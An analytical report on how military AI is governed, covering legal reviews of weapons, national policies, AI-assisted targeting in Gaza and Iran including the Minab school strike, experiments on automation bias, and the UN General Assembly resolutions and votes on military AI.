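Incident reporting gives an army some of the feedback that a software company gets from its customers. Suppose a unit notices that a program misidentifies irrigation pipes as rocket launchers. If the unit warns only its own analysts, another unit using the same version may bomb a farm. If it reports the fault and the version number to a central office, the office can suspend that function everywhere, add pipes to the test set and reconsider the program's class. The office also has a reason to keep the report secret, because an enemy could use pipes as decoys.

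Most countries will buy these systems instead of building them, as Arguello points out in *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*. Arguello, who spoke at the UN's June 2026 meeting on military AI, recommends that buyers check suppliers carefully, secure the ability to audit a system, and plan how to report incidents and retire the system safely. Otherwise buyers may become dependent on the supplier. For example, a small army whose supplier can update a targeting program remotely has little control over its own grading of the program unless the contract requires notice of each update and lets the army refuse it.

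### The legal review of new weapons

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". When governments drafted the protocol in the 1970s, some proposed that an international body judge whether new weapons were lawful instead, but the idea found little support, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*.

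Article 36 requires states to determine whether a weapon would be prohibited "in some or all circumstances", so a reviewer can approve a weapon with conditions, and legal review can partly serve as a grading system. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) suggests several conditions for AI systems that engineers cannot fully explain or predict: use only for defence, use only in stable surroundings, or direct human control throughout. If such conditions are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may have to reject the system.

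How much AI the article covers depends largely on the terms "means" and "new". Buchan counts non-weapon equipment as a means of warfare if it directly affects an army's offensive capability. Software that identifies targets therefore needs a review, but software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate does not. The target-recommendation program in the table would need one, and the maintenance program would not. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so it might not review a recommendation program unless its lawyers considered the program an integral part of a weapon.

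Buchan thinks an existing system counts as "new", and so needs another review, only after a material change. Software that defends an army's own network would need another review if it gained the ability to pursue attackers into their networks, but a drone made lighter to save fuel would not. Australia's guidance goes further and extends the review of autonomous weapons across their whole life, including their time in service. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* looks for guidance in the review of cyber weapons, which also evolve.

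The hard case is an update that changes the errors a weapon makes but not its function, such as a new recognition model that is still used to find radars. This kind of update seems to need a new review, even if it is not "material" on a narrow reading, because the lawyers approved the weapon partly because of test results that the update makes obsolete. A sensible compromise would be to agree at the first review which changes in the results will trigger a second.

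More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to carry out reviews. States that conduct reviews usually keep the results secret. The United States and Israel, which are not parties, conduct reviews as a matter of policy but do not accept that customary law obliges them to.

Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, find another legal basis for legal review in Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires states "to respect and to ensure respect" for humanitarian law. This would also bind the United States and Israel. Goussac and Liivoja think it suits AI better than Article 36 does, because it is not limited to weapons or to the period before use. Buchan agrees that the article requires a review, but only just before a weapon enters service, not during its development. By then, an army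 may have spent so much on the weapon that its lawyers find it hard to reject.

Reviewers also depend on companies for much of their information. Goussac and Liivoja note that developers hold most of the test data and expertise and may withhold them as trade secrets. A state remains legally responsible for the review even if it can't get what it needs to do it properly.

### What armed forces have in force

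The United States has the most detailed public rules of the major military powers. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires tests of hardware and software, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). It also requires training that covers a system's limitations and controls that are "readily understandable to trained operators".

It is less clear how much the directive's requirement for senior officials' approval has restrained anyone. When the Pentagon revised the directive in 2023, Breaking Defense reported that no programme was known to have needed that approval. Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions that trigger it, or some had received waivers, which the deputy secretary can grant for most of the process "in cases of urgent military need". Pentagon statements at the time were more ambiguous, so some programmes may have gone through the approval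 process without publicity.

President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 also requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The 2023 version came just over ten years after the original, so annual review is a real step towards agile governance, and it is more specific than anything China has published. But frequent revision can also loosen rules. A week after the memorandum, US senator Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth what he would do to reduce the risks if the new version compressed testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

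NATO's members agreed on six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. Under the reliability principle, members should clearly define the uses of each application and test it within those uses throughout its life. Governability includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles are political commitments, and each member decides how to put them into its own rules.

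Those national rules differ. Denmark requires reviews of all weapons, weapon systems and delivery systems. The Netherlands and Switzerland have said that a reviewer must consider a missile's targeting sensor along with the missile. Britain's published policy requires another review after "any change" in a system's use or capability, a stricter test than Buchan's. Taken literally, the British policy would cover most updates to a targeting program. France has proposed that states exchange information on their review procedures. Goussac and Liivoja think this could build confidence even if governments keep the results of individual reviews secret.

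China has been a party to Additional Protocol I since 1983, so Article 36 binds it. Its National Defense Law affirms that the armed forces must observe the country's treaties, and its military standards refer to the law of war. But China has published no detailed procedure for reviewing weapons, according to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III* (2026). The institute, which is part of the US military academy at West Point, acknowledges that Western systems are not uniformly transparent either.

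In March 2026 a Chinese state company demonstrated Atlas, a system in which one operator directs up to 96 drones. The company said the drones could tell targets apart, divide up tasks and carry out precision strikes by themselves. Under the illustrative grading, Atlas would belong in the highest class. Outsiders can't tell whether China has graded it or what tests it had to pass.

The Jamestown Foundation's *CMC Reshapes PLA Political Work System* notes that China's armed forces have recently made a practice of withholding the full text of new regulations, so secret rules on military AI may exist. China's civilian authorities have been more open. They published a draft regulation on ethics reviews for companies and universities that develop AI, invited comments, and released a trial version in April 2026, according to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics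 Management Services*. Other governments can see how China revises its civilian rules but not whether it revises its military ones, which makes its support for agile governance of military AI harder to judge.

### Flexible rules and binding ones

The main objection to agile governance is that governments can use flexible rules to avoid binding ones. The British group Article 36 (2016) recorded that, at talks on autonomous weapons a decade ago, some states suggested wider use of national weapons reviews as a necessary step, particularly while no treaty existed. There is still no treaty, and many states probably still don't review their weapons.

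Legal reviews would not fill the gap even if every state conducted them. Goussac and Liivoja argue that reviews apply existing law and cannot settle how much human involvement the law should require or which uses it should forbid. Reviews also do not lead states to interpret the law in the same way. Under China's 2022 proposal, two armies could classify the same munition differently and both claim to have followed the principle.

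Supporters of flexible rules reply that treaties are too slow. According to Geopolitechs, Jin Liang of Beijing Daily said that AI changes far faster than governments can write rules, and gave this as a reason why neither China nor the United States signed at A Coruña. This is a good argument against putting technical detail in a treaty, because a treaty that specified the number of test flights or named a type of neural network would soon be out of date. It is a weaker argument against a ban on weapons that select people as targets, because such a ban does not depend on which model a weapon uses. A government could still argue that much more accurate weapons would weaken the case for the ban, but that would justify reviewing the treaty rather than having none.

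Treaties can also change. After the laser protocol, the parties to the CCW tightened the protocol on mines in 1996 and added another on unexploded munitions in 2003. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer model because its rules are graded. It divides chemicals into three schedules with different controls, and its parties can update the lists without renegotiating the treaty. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, they took about 20 months to agree to add the Novichok family of agents. That is slow compared with software development but much faster than the talks on autonomous weapons.

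The delay in Geneva is due more to disagreement than to the legal form of the result. REAIM's texts are all non-binding, yet the most specific one still received fewer endorsements than the others.

China's own paper combines binding and flexible rules. It proposes a legal ban on "unacceptable" weapons, modelled on the laser protocol, and national regulation for the rest. The experts who begin work in 2027 could adopt a similar division, with broader prohibitions in the main text and testing standards in an annex that the parties update at review conferences. Under the consensus rule, however, a single state could block every update, so the experts would also need to write an easier amendment procedure for the annex.

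## Harm to civilians and AI-assisted targeting

Most rules governments have proposed for military AI concern weapons. In Gaza and Iran, however, AI mainly helped people decide what to attack, and people then approved the strikes. A missile that an officer aims and launches is under human control by almost any definition, even if the officer chose the target in 20 seconds from a list that software compiled.

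### Why governments write about civilians

Both China and the states behind the American declaration mention the protection of civilians in their principles. One reason is that humanitarian law already requires it, so the promise adds little to their existing obligations. Such language also gives governments common ground with humanitarian organisations. In *A humanitarian perspective on military AI*, written for a 2023 security forum in Beijing, the ICRC welcomed China's "people-centred approach" and connected it with its own "human-centred" one. The ICRC's version is more specific because it concerns the control and judgement of the people who have legal duties in war.

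Rival governments also use concern for civilians in their arguments with each other. China's defence ministry invoked it in March 2026 to criticise American forces, while American officials say that better software leads to better decisions. Both could be sincere, because AI can help an army avoid civilians but can also help it attack more places than it can properly check.

Attackers often kill civilians because they don't know who is there. The argument for AI is that software can search far more evidence than people can. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites a satellite company's estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Drew Cukor, the first director of the Pentagon's Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Analysts could use the time software saves to check, for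 example, whether a barracks has become a clinic.

Critics fear that armies will use the time AI saves to carry out more strikes rather than to spend longer on each target. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 American soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the invasion of Iraq. In principle, an army with 2,000 staff could now spend a hundred times as long on each target, or process a hundred times as many.

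There is little evidence so far that AI has reduced civilian harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, looked at Somalia, where American forces introduced Maven's software in December 2017. Civilian harm increased, and Shabibi found no sign that the software had reduced it. This doesn't prove that AI caused the increase, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017, and the number of strikes that used Maven is still secret.

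Shabibi also describes a 2019 raid in Syria during which Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, but could not identify who was in it. The commander ordered an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm workers driving home from an olive press, but the US military rejected the claim.

Figures on recognition accuracy are of little use for estimating mistaken strikes, because they measure how well software labels objects. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather, Maven's score fell below 30%. CSIS reports that the system has improved a great deal since.

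### One recommendation from data to strike

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon, combines intelligence on one map and lets users plan strikes from it. Suppose it suggests a building on the edge of a naval base as a target. The table follows that suggestion through the stages described by CSIS and by Albergotti (2026) in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The possible mistakes are illustrations.

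| Stage | What the software does | What a person can do | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Combines images, radar, intercepted signals and database records | Correct or update a record | The record is ten years old |
| Detection | Labels objects and draws a box around them | Confirm or reject the label | A bus looks like a missile launcher |
| List | Sorts possible targets and ranks them by importance | Remove one or ask for more evidence | Staff read a high rank as proof |
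| Final review, 24 to 48 hours before | Compares old and new images, if someone asks | Check that the target is still military | Reviewers consult the same old record |
| Choice of weapon | Ranks aircraft and missiles by time, distance and fuel | Choose a smaller weapon or a safer hour | The quickest option arrives during school hours |
| Approval | Sends the order from the same screen | Refuse or delay | The commander approves out of habit |
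| Afterwards | Reads damage reports and suggests new targets | Report a mistake and suspend similar strikes | Nobody finds out who was inside |

A person can stop a strike at every stage before launch. But later reviewers depend on what earlier ones saw, so several approvals may amount to one real check. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. This was slow, but each transfer gave somebody another chance to notice a problem.

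AI's role varies from strike to strike. Albergotti's sources said that the armed forces mostly use it to find unknown or moving targets. Fixed sites usually come from lists that analysts have compiled over decades and military lawyers have examined. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), commanders could also use Maven with Anthropic's language model Claude to list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

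### Israeli systems in Gaza

The Israeli army has publicly described a program called the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures to attack. In 2023 it said that an analyst examines each recommendation, and that the goal is a complete match between the program's recommendation and the analyst's own identification. A complete match could mean that the software is excellent, or that analysts always agree with it. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the army, said that the army used to find 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 a day in the 2021 fighting.

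The most serious allegations concern Lavender, a program that reportedly rated people instead of buildings. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its partner Local Call published interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it after checking a sample and finding it right about 90% of the time. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers also said that in the early weeks the army accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior fighter it attacked.

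The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack, and said that analysts must independently verify each target under international law.

The army has confirmed that both systems exist, but it disputes what Lavender did and how carefully people checked its results. The figures of 37,000 people, 20 seconds and 90% come from the officers. The allegation about accepted deaths has more support. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order at the start of the war had let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed but maintained that they were lawful. Because people set that limit, it would have endangered families even if Lavender had never made a mistake.

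### Maven in the strikes on Iran

The United States used Maven on a larger scale in its campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to a White House count that Klare reports. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* notes that commentators quickly drew parallels with Gaza, but describes the scale and pace of the joint American and Israeli operations as new. By September, more than 100,000 defence personnel were using Maven, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

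American officials defend the system as a faster way to support human decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said that AI tools can do in seconds work that took hours or days, and that humans would always make the final decision, RTÉ reported. The White House maintained that every target was a legitimate military one. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

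The worst known mistake happened on the first morning, when missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Earlier counts were higher, and Iranian state media reported 182 deaths.

It is well established that the missiles were American. The UN mission attributed the attack to the United States, and American investigators reached the same preliminary conclusion in March. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility, although Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Many accounts report that American records still listed the school as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard site.

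Other findings come from unnamed sources quoted in the press. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019, but the targeting staff never saw the analyst's note because their systems were not connected. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts that three people told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed repeated warnings that the intelligence was out of date. The warnings were built into the target-development platform, and the commanders reportedly ignored them for "expediency".

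AI's role is the most disputed part of the story. In March, officials told The New York Times that human error, not new technology, was probably to blame. Albergotti's sources agreed and said that an internet search could have revealed the school. Bloomberg later reported a larger role for AI. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, Maven included the site among the first day's recommended targets, and some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts.

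These accounts are compatible. People had failed to update the record, and software then put it on a list that people had little time to question. If CNN's and Bloomberg's sources are both right, staff accepted the computer's target recommendation but overrode its warning about the data. Haste was a factor in both decisions, so replacing the software would not have been enough.

Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that the attack violated the laws of war and was not "a blameless mistake", because the United States had failed to take all feasible precautions. The UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for that crime or whether the attacker must have known that the target was civilian. If CNN's sources are right that warnings were ignored, the charge of recklessness is much stronger.

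Officials have said little. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said American forces "never target civilians", and that his office referred questions about AI to Central Command, which declined to comment. President Trump doubted that there could be a conclusive report. In April, an outside general gave Central Command the findings of an investigation, but the command had not released them by July, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. One of Cohen's sources complained that the command had "locked down" information that might have helped other commanders avoid mistakes. A US official replied that the failures went back years and needed further examination. In October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections.

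Central Command changed its procedures and worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir to make dozens of changes to the Maven system. Maven can now flag inconsistent intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. It still cannot correct the military's main intelligence databases, so someone has to act on what it flags.

### How volume, error and review time combine

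A mistaken strike requires a wrong recommendation that nobody catches. If *N* is the number of recommendations, *e* the share that are wrong, and *c* the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch, then:

mistaken approvals = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

The officers' figures for Lavender are *N* = 37,000 and *e* = 10%, which would mean 3,700 people were wrongly marked. Nobody has published a value for *c*, so the table assumes that reviewers catch more mistakes when they have more time.

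| Time per person | Total review time | Mistakes caught (assumed) | Mistaken approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 10% | 3,330 |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 hours | 50% | 1,850 |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | 80% | 740 |

Ten officers working 40 hours a week could finish the quick review in about three days, but the half-hour review would take them 46 weeks. An army in a hurry therefore has a strong incentive to choose the quick review. The table is not an estimate of how many people died by mistake, because the army did not attack everyone on the list.

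There is no public error rate for the targeting in Iran. Each 1% of uncaught errors among 13,000 targets would mean 130 wrong places. CSIS describes 1,000 targets in a day as ten times what was possible before Maven. If the old process handled 100 targets a day with 4% uncaught errors, and the new one handles 1,000 with 2%, mistaken strikes would rise from 4 a day to 20 despite the lower error rate.

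A supporter of AI could answer that it saves lives, because the older process would have attacked the same 1,000 targets over ten days and made 40 mistakes. This is right if the target list is fixed, but not if speed makes the list longer. Klare reports that Maven can produce new target lists within minutes of reading the damage reports. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former State Department official Steven Feldstein says that the systems mainly generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". This suggests that the list does grow, at least in this war.

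More review time helps only if reviewers check a targeting recommendation against evidence it wasn't based on. At Minab, an analyst could have spent an hour comparing the recommendation with the military database and found that they matched perfectly, because the recommendation came from outdated military records. Spending ten minutes on recent images or a list of local schools would have been more useful.

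### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine even when other evidence contradicts it. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges showed it was wrong.

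In two experiments published in 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested how 558 people made simulated decisions to kill. Participants briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, then had to say from memory whether one of the images showed an enemy or a civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could then change their answer. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their decision in most cases. Because its advice was random, their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

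In a 2024 paper, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn examined who is most likely to defer to AI. In their experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Responses to the advice also depended on the difficulty of the task and how the adviser's competence was described.

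None of these participants was a trained targeting analyst, and seeing an image for less than a second is very different from reviewing a file of intelligence. Professionals may do better, though perhaps not when they are tired and have hundreds of files to get through. The third experiment also suggests that a short introductory course may give soldiers confidence in the software without teaching them where it fails.

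The main implication for military rules is that a human signature is weak evidence of human judgement. Requiring analysts to record their own opinion before they see the machine's recommendation would help, but it isn't enough, since Holbrook's participants did that and still changed their minds. An army could require new evidence before an analyst switches to supporting a strike, and send disagreements to a second person. It could also measure deference by adding known false targets to the list during exercises. If analysts approved 40 of 50 false targets, their commander would know that the final check was catching only a fifth of the mistakes.

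### What humanitarian and human rights groups asked for

The ICRC, Human Rights Watch and Privacy International all want binding rules on autonomous weapons, but such rules would not cover most of what happened in Gaza or Iran. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not apply to Lavender, because an officer approved each attack. The ICRC therefore addressed decision-support systems separately in its 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, asking that they help people make the decisions the law requires of them without replacing their judgement.

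Human Rights Watch asked for a treaty on autonomous weapons in an April 2025 report. In a March 2026 statement to the UN Human Rights Council, Human Rights Watch (2026) also called on the United States to investigate the Minab attack as a war crime, and on the council to press for independent investigations of all violations in the conflict.

Privacy International made the broadest proposal. Its *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026), published for the UN meeting in Geneva that June, asks states for a moratorium on AI for the use of force, including decision-support systems, until international rules and safeguards are in place. The group also says that companies should stop supplying such systems during the moratorium, and that they should disclose what personal data armed forces may process with their products and on what legal basis.

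The demand about data arises because an army may use these systems to build a target list from phone records, face scans and patterns of movement that it collected long before anyone planned an attack. Joris and colleagues argue that human rights law, including the right to privacy, governs that collection whether or not the army later uses the data in a war. They complain that delegates in Geneva mostly treated the data as a neutral technical input.

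Most delegations in Geneva affirmed that humanitarian and human rights law both apply to military AI, and then mainly discussed humanitarian law. Klare reports that they considered restrictions ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, but reached no consensus. Russia rejected any binding measure. Neither Israel nor most of the large technology companies took an active part.

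A full moratorium on AI-assisted targeting might also stop an army from using software to discover that a target is a school. A narrower version could ban tools that add targets to a list but allow those that only flag possible problems with targets already on it. The banned tools are more dangerous because their mistakes can kill civilians, while mistakes by the permitted tools usually only delay a strike. Commanders might still treat the absence of a warning as permission to attack, so they would need to check recent evidence themselves.

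## What the General Assembly adopted and who opposed it

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons do not cover software that recommends targets to people, so governments have discussed that software mainly in the General Assembly. The Netherlands and South Korea started this work in 2024. Each year they propose a draft resolution in October, the First Committee votes on it, and the full Assembly votes again, usually in December. In each resolution the Assembly also gives the UN a task for the following year, and the sponsors use the result to write the next draft.

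### The first resolution

The Assembly adopted its first text on military AI, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (UN General Assembly, 2024), on 24 December 2024 as resolution 79/239. The vote was 159 to 2, with 5 abstentions. Russia voted against, and the United States voted in favour.

A UN resolution has a preamble, where the Assembly explains its reasons, and numbered operative paragraphs, where it states what it affirms, requests or decides. A principle in the preamble therefore has less weight. The table shows where the main principles ended up.

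| Principle | Treatment in resolution 79/239 |
|---|---|
| International law applies to military AI | Operative paragraph |
| Help for developing countries | Operative paragraph, but voluntary |
| Human control | Preamble, as one of the safeguards states need |
| People-centred approach | Preamble, as "human-centric" AI, without a definition |
| Prevention of an arms race | Preamble, as a risk |
| No absolute military advantage | Absent |
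| Agile governance or graded rules | Absent |
| Legal review of new weapons | Absent |
| Human decisions on nuclear weapons | Absent |
| Ability to stop a weapon | Absent |

The operative paragraph on law covers the whole life of a system, from "pre-design" to decommissioning, and names the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law. But the Assembly affirmed only that international law "applies to matters governed by it", so a government that thinks human rights law does not govern combat could still accept that wording.

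The clause on human control is also loose. Under it, states should have safeguards, some of which should "relate to human judgment and control" when armies use force. Because a training course relates to control, an army could satisfy the clause by offering one, without giving anyone the power to halt an attack.

The Assembly defined "responsible application" as human-centric, accountable, safe, secure and trustworthy AI that complies with international law, but it set no test for any of these adjectives. The text was therefore easy to support, and both China and the United States supported it. It omits China's language on military advantage and sets no standard that would have slowed an American programme.

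### The Secretary-General's report

Most of the other operative paragraphs encourage states to talk and share knowledge, but the General Assembly firmly instructed the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI, "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". The Secretary-General's resulting report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025), was published that June as document A/80/78.

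It reproduces 50 submissions: 31 from member states, one from the European Union and 18 from other organisations, including one company, Microsoft. China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom replied by the April deadline, but the United States did not. Egypt was the only African state that replied in time. A summary of states' views based on these submissions therefore relies heavily on Europe, Asia and Latin America.

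States named five general concerns: AI leaves people less time to decide; humans may lose control, especially over the use of force; others may misuse the technology; users may trust it too much; and the gap between advanced and less advanced countries may widen. Several states feared an arms race, and somebody suggested that AI could shift the advantage from defence to attack. Robert Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when attack had the advantage. Technical concerns ranged from poisoned data to dependence on outside suppliers. States also saw benefits, including help with verifying arms control agreements and investigating civilian casualties.

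The summary doesn't attribute views to individual states, but its wording gives a rough idea of how much support each view had. "Many States" stressed human control and responsibility at all times, and "several" worried about an arms race. China's best-known demand, that states refrain from seeking absolute military advantage, had little visible backing in 2025. It appears only as a view that "was expressed", probably by very few governments besides China.

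States proposed that future talks cover compliance with the law, human dignity, shared definitions, confidence-building measures, autonomy in the use of force, systems that directly support combat, and control of data. They disagreed more openly about what the talks should produce and where to hold them. Some wanted a binding framework, while others saw no need for new law at present. Several opposed even the idea of norms for "responsible" use because there was no consensus on it. Suggested forums included the CCW's expert group, the Disarmament Commission, the Security Council and a new working group open to every state.

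In his own conclusions, António Guterres called machines with the power and discretion to kill people "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant" and warned that civilian AI could move into military use with little oversight. He recommended that the Assembly take concrete steps towards "a dedicated and inclusive process" at its next session.

### Seven governments on control, technology and new rules

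The next table compares the positions of seven governments. Argentina's comes from its submission to the report. India's comes from NDTV's summary of a June 2026 speech and from India's explanation of vote in November 2025. The other five explained their votes at the same November meeting. UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025) is a machine-generated transcript of that meeting and contains some errors. The last column gives each government's vote on the second resolution in the full Assembly.

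| State | Human control | Competition and access to technology | New rules | Vote, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | "Significant human control" as a condition of policy | AI may entrench gaps between states | Avoid general or premature regulation | Abstained |
| Egypt | Needs clear definition, not "thinned out" references | Deal with risks before opportunities | Stronger language on the law | For |
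| India | Accountability "cannot be transferred to machines" | Fair access, especially for developing countries | Informal initiatives should support existing talks | For |
| Iran | Not addressed | No monopoly by a few countries | Study first whether new law is needed | Abstained |
| Mexico | Wants a clear reference to significant human control | Countries that already use military AI have an advantage in the debate | Opposes undefined "responsible use" | For |
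| Russia | Not addressed | Opposes exaggerating the risks | Analyse how existing law applies | Against |
| United States | Not addressed | UN control would stifle innovation | None through the UN | Against |

Unequal access to technology comes up more often here than an arms race. This makes sense for countries without advanced AI forces, which are not in the race themselves and may fear a rule that protects the countries that built such forces first. Export controls could have that effect if supplier countries alone decided which buyers were "responsible". Iran, which is under heavy sanctions, complained that the notion of responsible application was "selective and restrictive".

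The statements also show that a government's vote is a poor guide to its views. Mexico and Egypt voted yes but wanted more on human control. Argentina firmly called for human control but abstained. Iran abstained partly because it thought it premature to claim that the law of war fully applies to AI, a doubt that hardly any other government shares.

### The second resolution and its opponents

The 2025 draft by the Netherlands and South Korea called for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva rather than the dedicated process that Guterres had recommended. The Dutch delegate said the sponsors preferred gradual steps without a fixed endpoint because some states were ready to move quickly while others were still working out a national approach. More than 60 states co-sponsored the draft.

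The First Committee approved the draft resolution on 6 November by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. On 1 December the Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/58 by 167 to 5, again with 5 abstentions. According to the United Nations, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained.

The US delegation told the committee that the Trump administration would reject all UN efforts "to assert control over AI". It argued that the resolution could start a process leading to a global regime over the technology and American "war fighters", which would violate national sovereignty. It also rejected any reference to human rights law. It said the United States was already the "gold standard" for military AI, having been the first to issue a policy on autonomous weapons. It welcomed talks outside the UN.

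The first objection is far-fetched as a description of the text. The meeting could not adopt rules, and the UN secretariat estimated its extra cost at $77,600, mostly for services such as interpretation. The objection was more accurate as a prediction, since Guterres had already recommended a dedicated process, most states at the meeting would also call for a new UN process, and the sponsors' next draft went further. A government that opposes any UN role has a reason to object at the first step. But none of these steps comes close to central control, because the Assembly can't give orders to an army.

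The United States objected to the inclusion of human rights law, but in 2024 it had voted for a resolution that affirmed in an operative paragraph that this law applies. Klare connects the change in its vote with President Trump's aim of "global dominance" in AI. The change of administration explains the new vote better than any change in the resolution's wording.

Like the United States, India and Russia resisted the human rights clause. India declared that it accepts no obligations under human rights law in armed conflict, and Russia called the clause counterproductive. The clause has practical consequences because whether human rights law applies can determine what a targeting program may be used for. Suppose an army uses AI to find a suspected militant who is asleep at home. Humanitarian law allows soldiers to attack an enemy fighter who poses no immediate threat. Under human rights law,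 the state normally has to try to arrest a suspect and may kill only when it is strictly necessary to protect life.

Russia has voted no from the start. Its delegate called the text an attempt to promote an "exclusively Western approach" based on responsible use, and said that humanitarian law does not use terms such as "human-centred" and "trustworthy". Russia argued that the sponsors exaggerated the dangers and that AI can make weapons more effective and reduce errors. It objected to references to the REAIM summits and to a role for campaigners and companies. It also saw no need to pay for a meeting when the Disarmament Commission could hold the same discussion at no extra cost.

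The complaint about vocabulary has some merit. Mexico, which voted yes, similarly said that states had not yet agreed what "responsible" means and that the sponsors seemed to be deciding it for them. The argument about cost is weaker. The commission was free of charge, but it could not meet formally in 2026 because the United States had objected to its agenda.

Russia and the United States were thus on the same side for different reasons. Russia accepts UN talks on AI if it can block the outcome, while the United States prefers to keep the subject out of the UN. A year later, Russia pushed through a committee draft on the UN's role in civilian AI despite Western resistance, according to its deputy UN ambassador, quoted in RT (2026).

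Russia and Iran both announced that they would vote against the preamble's paragraph on responsible application, and Reaching Critical Will records exactly two votes against it in the committee. If those votes were theirs, the United States opposed the resolution but did not vote against that paragraph. It had helped to spread the phrase through its own declaration.

### Three days in Geneva

The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026 and were open to states, international organisations, researchers, campaigners and companies. Some of the discussion was basic. According to the agenda, UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the second session began with the question "What is the 'military domain'?" and then turned to what "responsibility" means. Three sessions covered a system's life cycle, from the first design choices to the decision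 to retire it. Others covered links with biology, chemistry and nuclear weapons, help for poorer countries, and next steps.

The United States stayed away, but the listed speakers still included a director from Microsoft and researchers from Johns Hopkins University, Tsinghua University and the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy. A Turkish defence company and an Indian drone maker were also listed. Some people who know American systems well could therefore contribute, although none of them could commit the US government to anything.

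India's ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, warned of competing sets of rules. He argued that informal initiatives and those limited to small groups of states should "reinforce and enrich" the established talks, and that rules must not stigmatise the technology. He offered India's framework for trustworthy AI in defence as a model.

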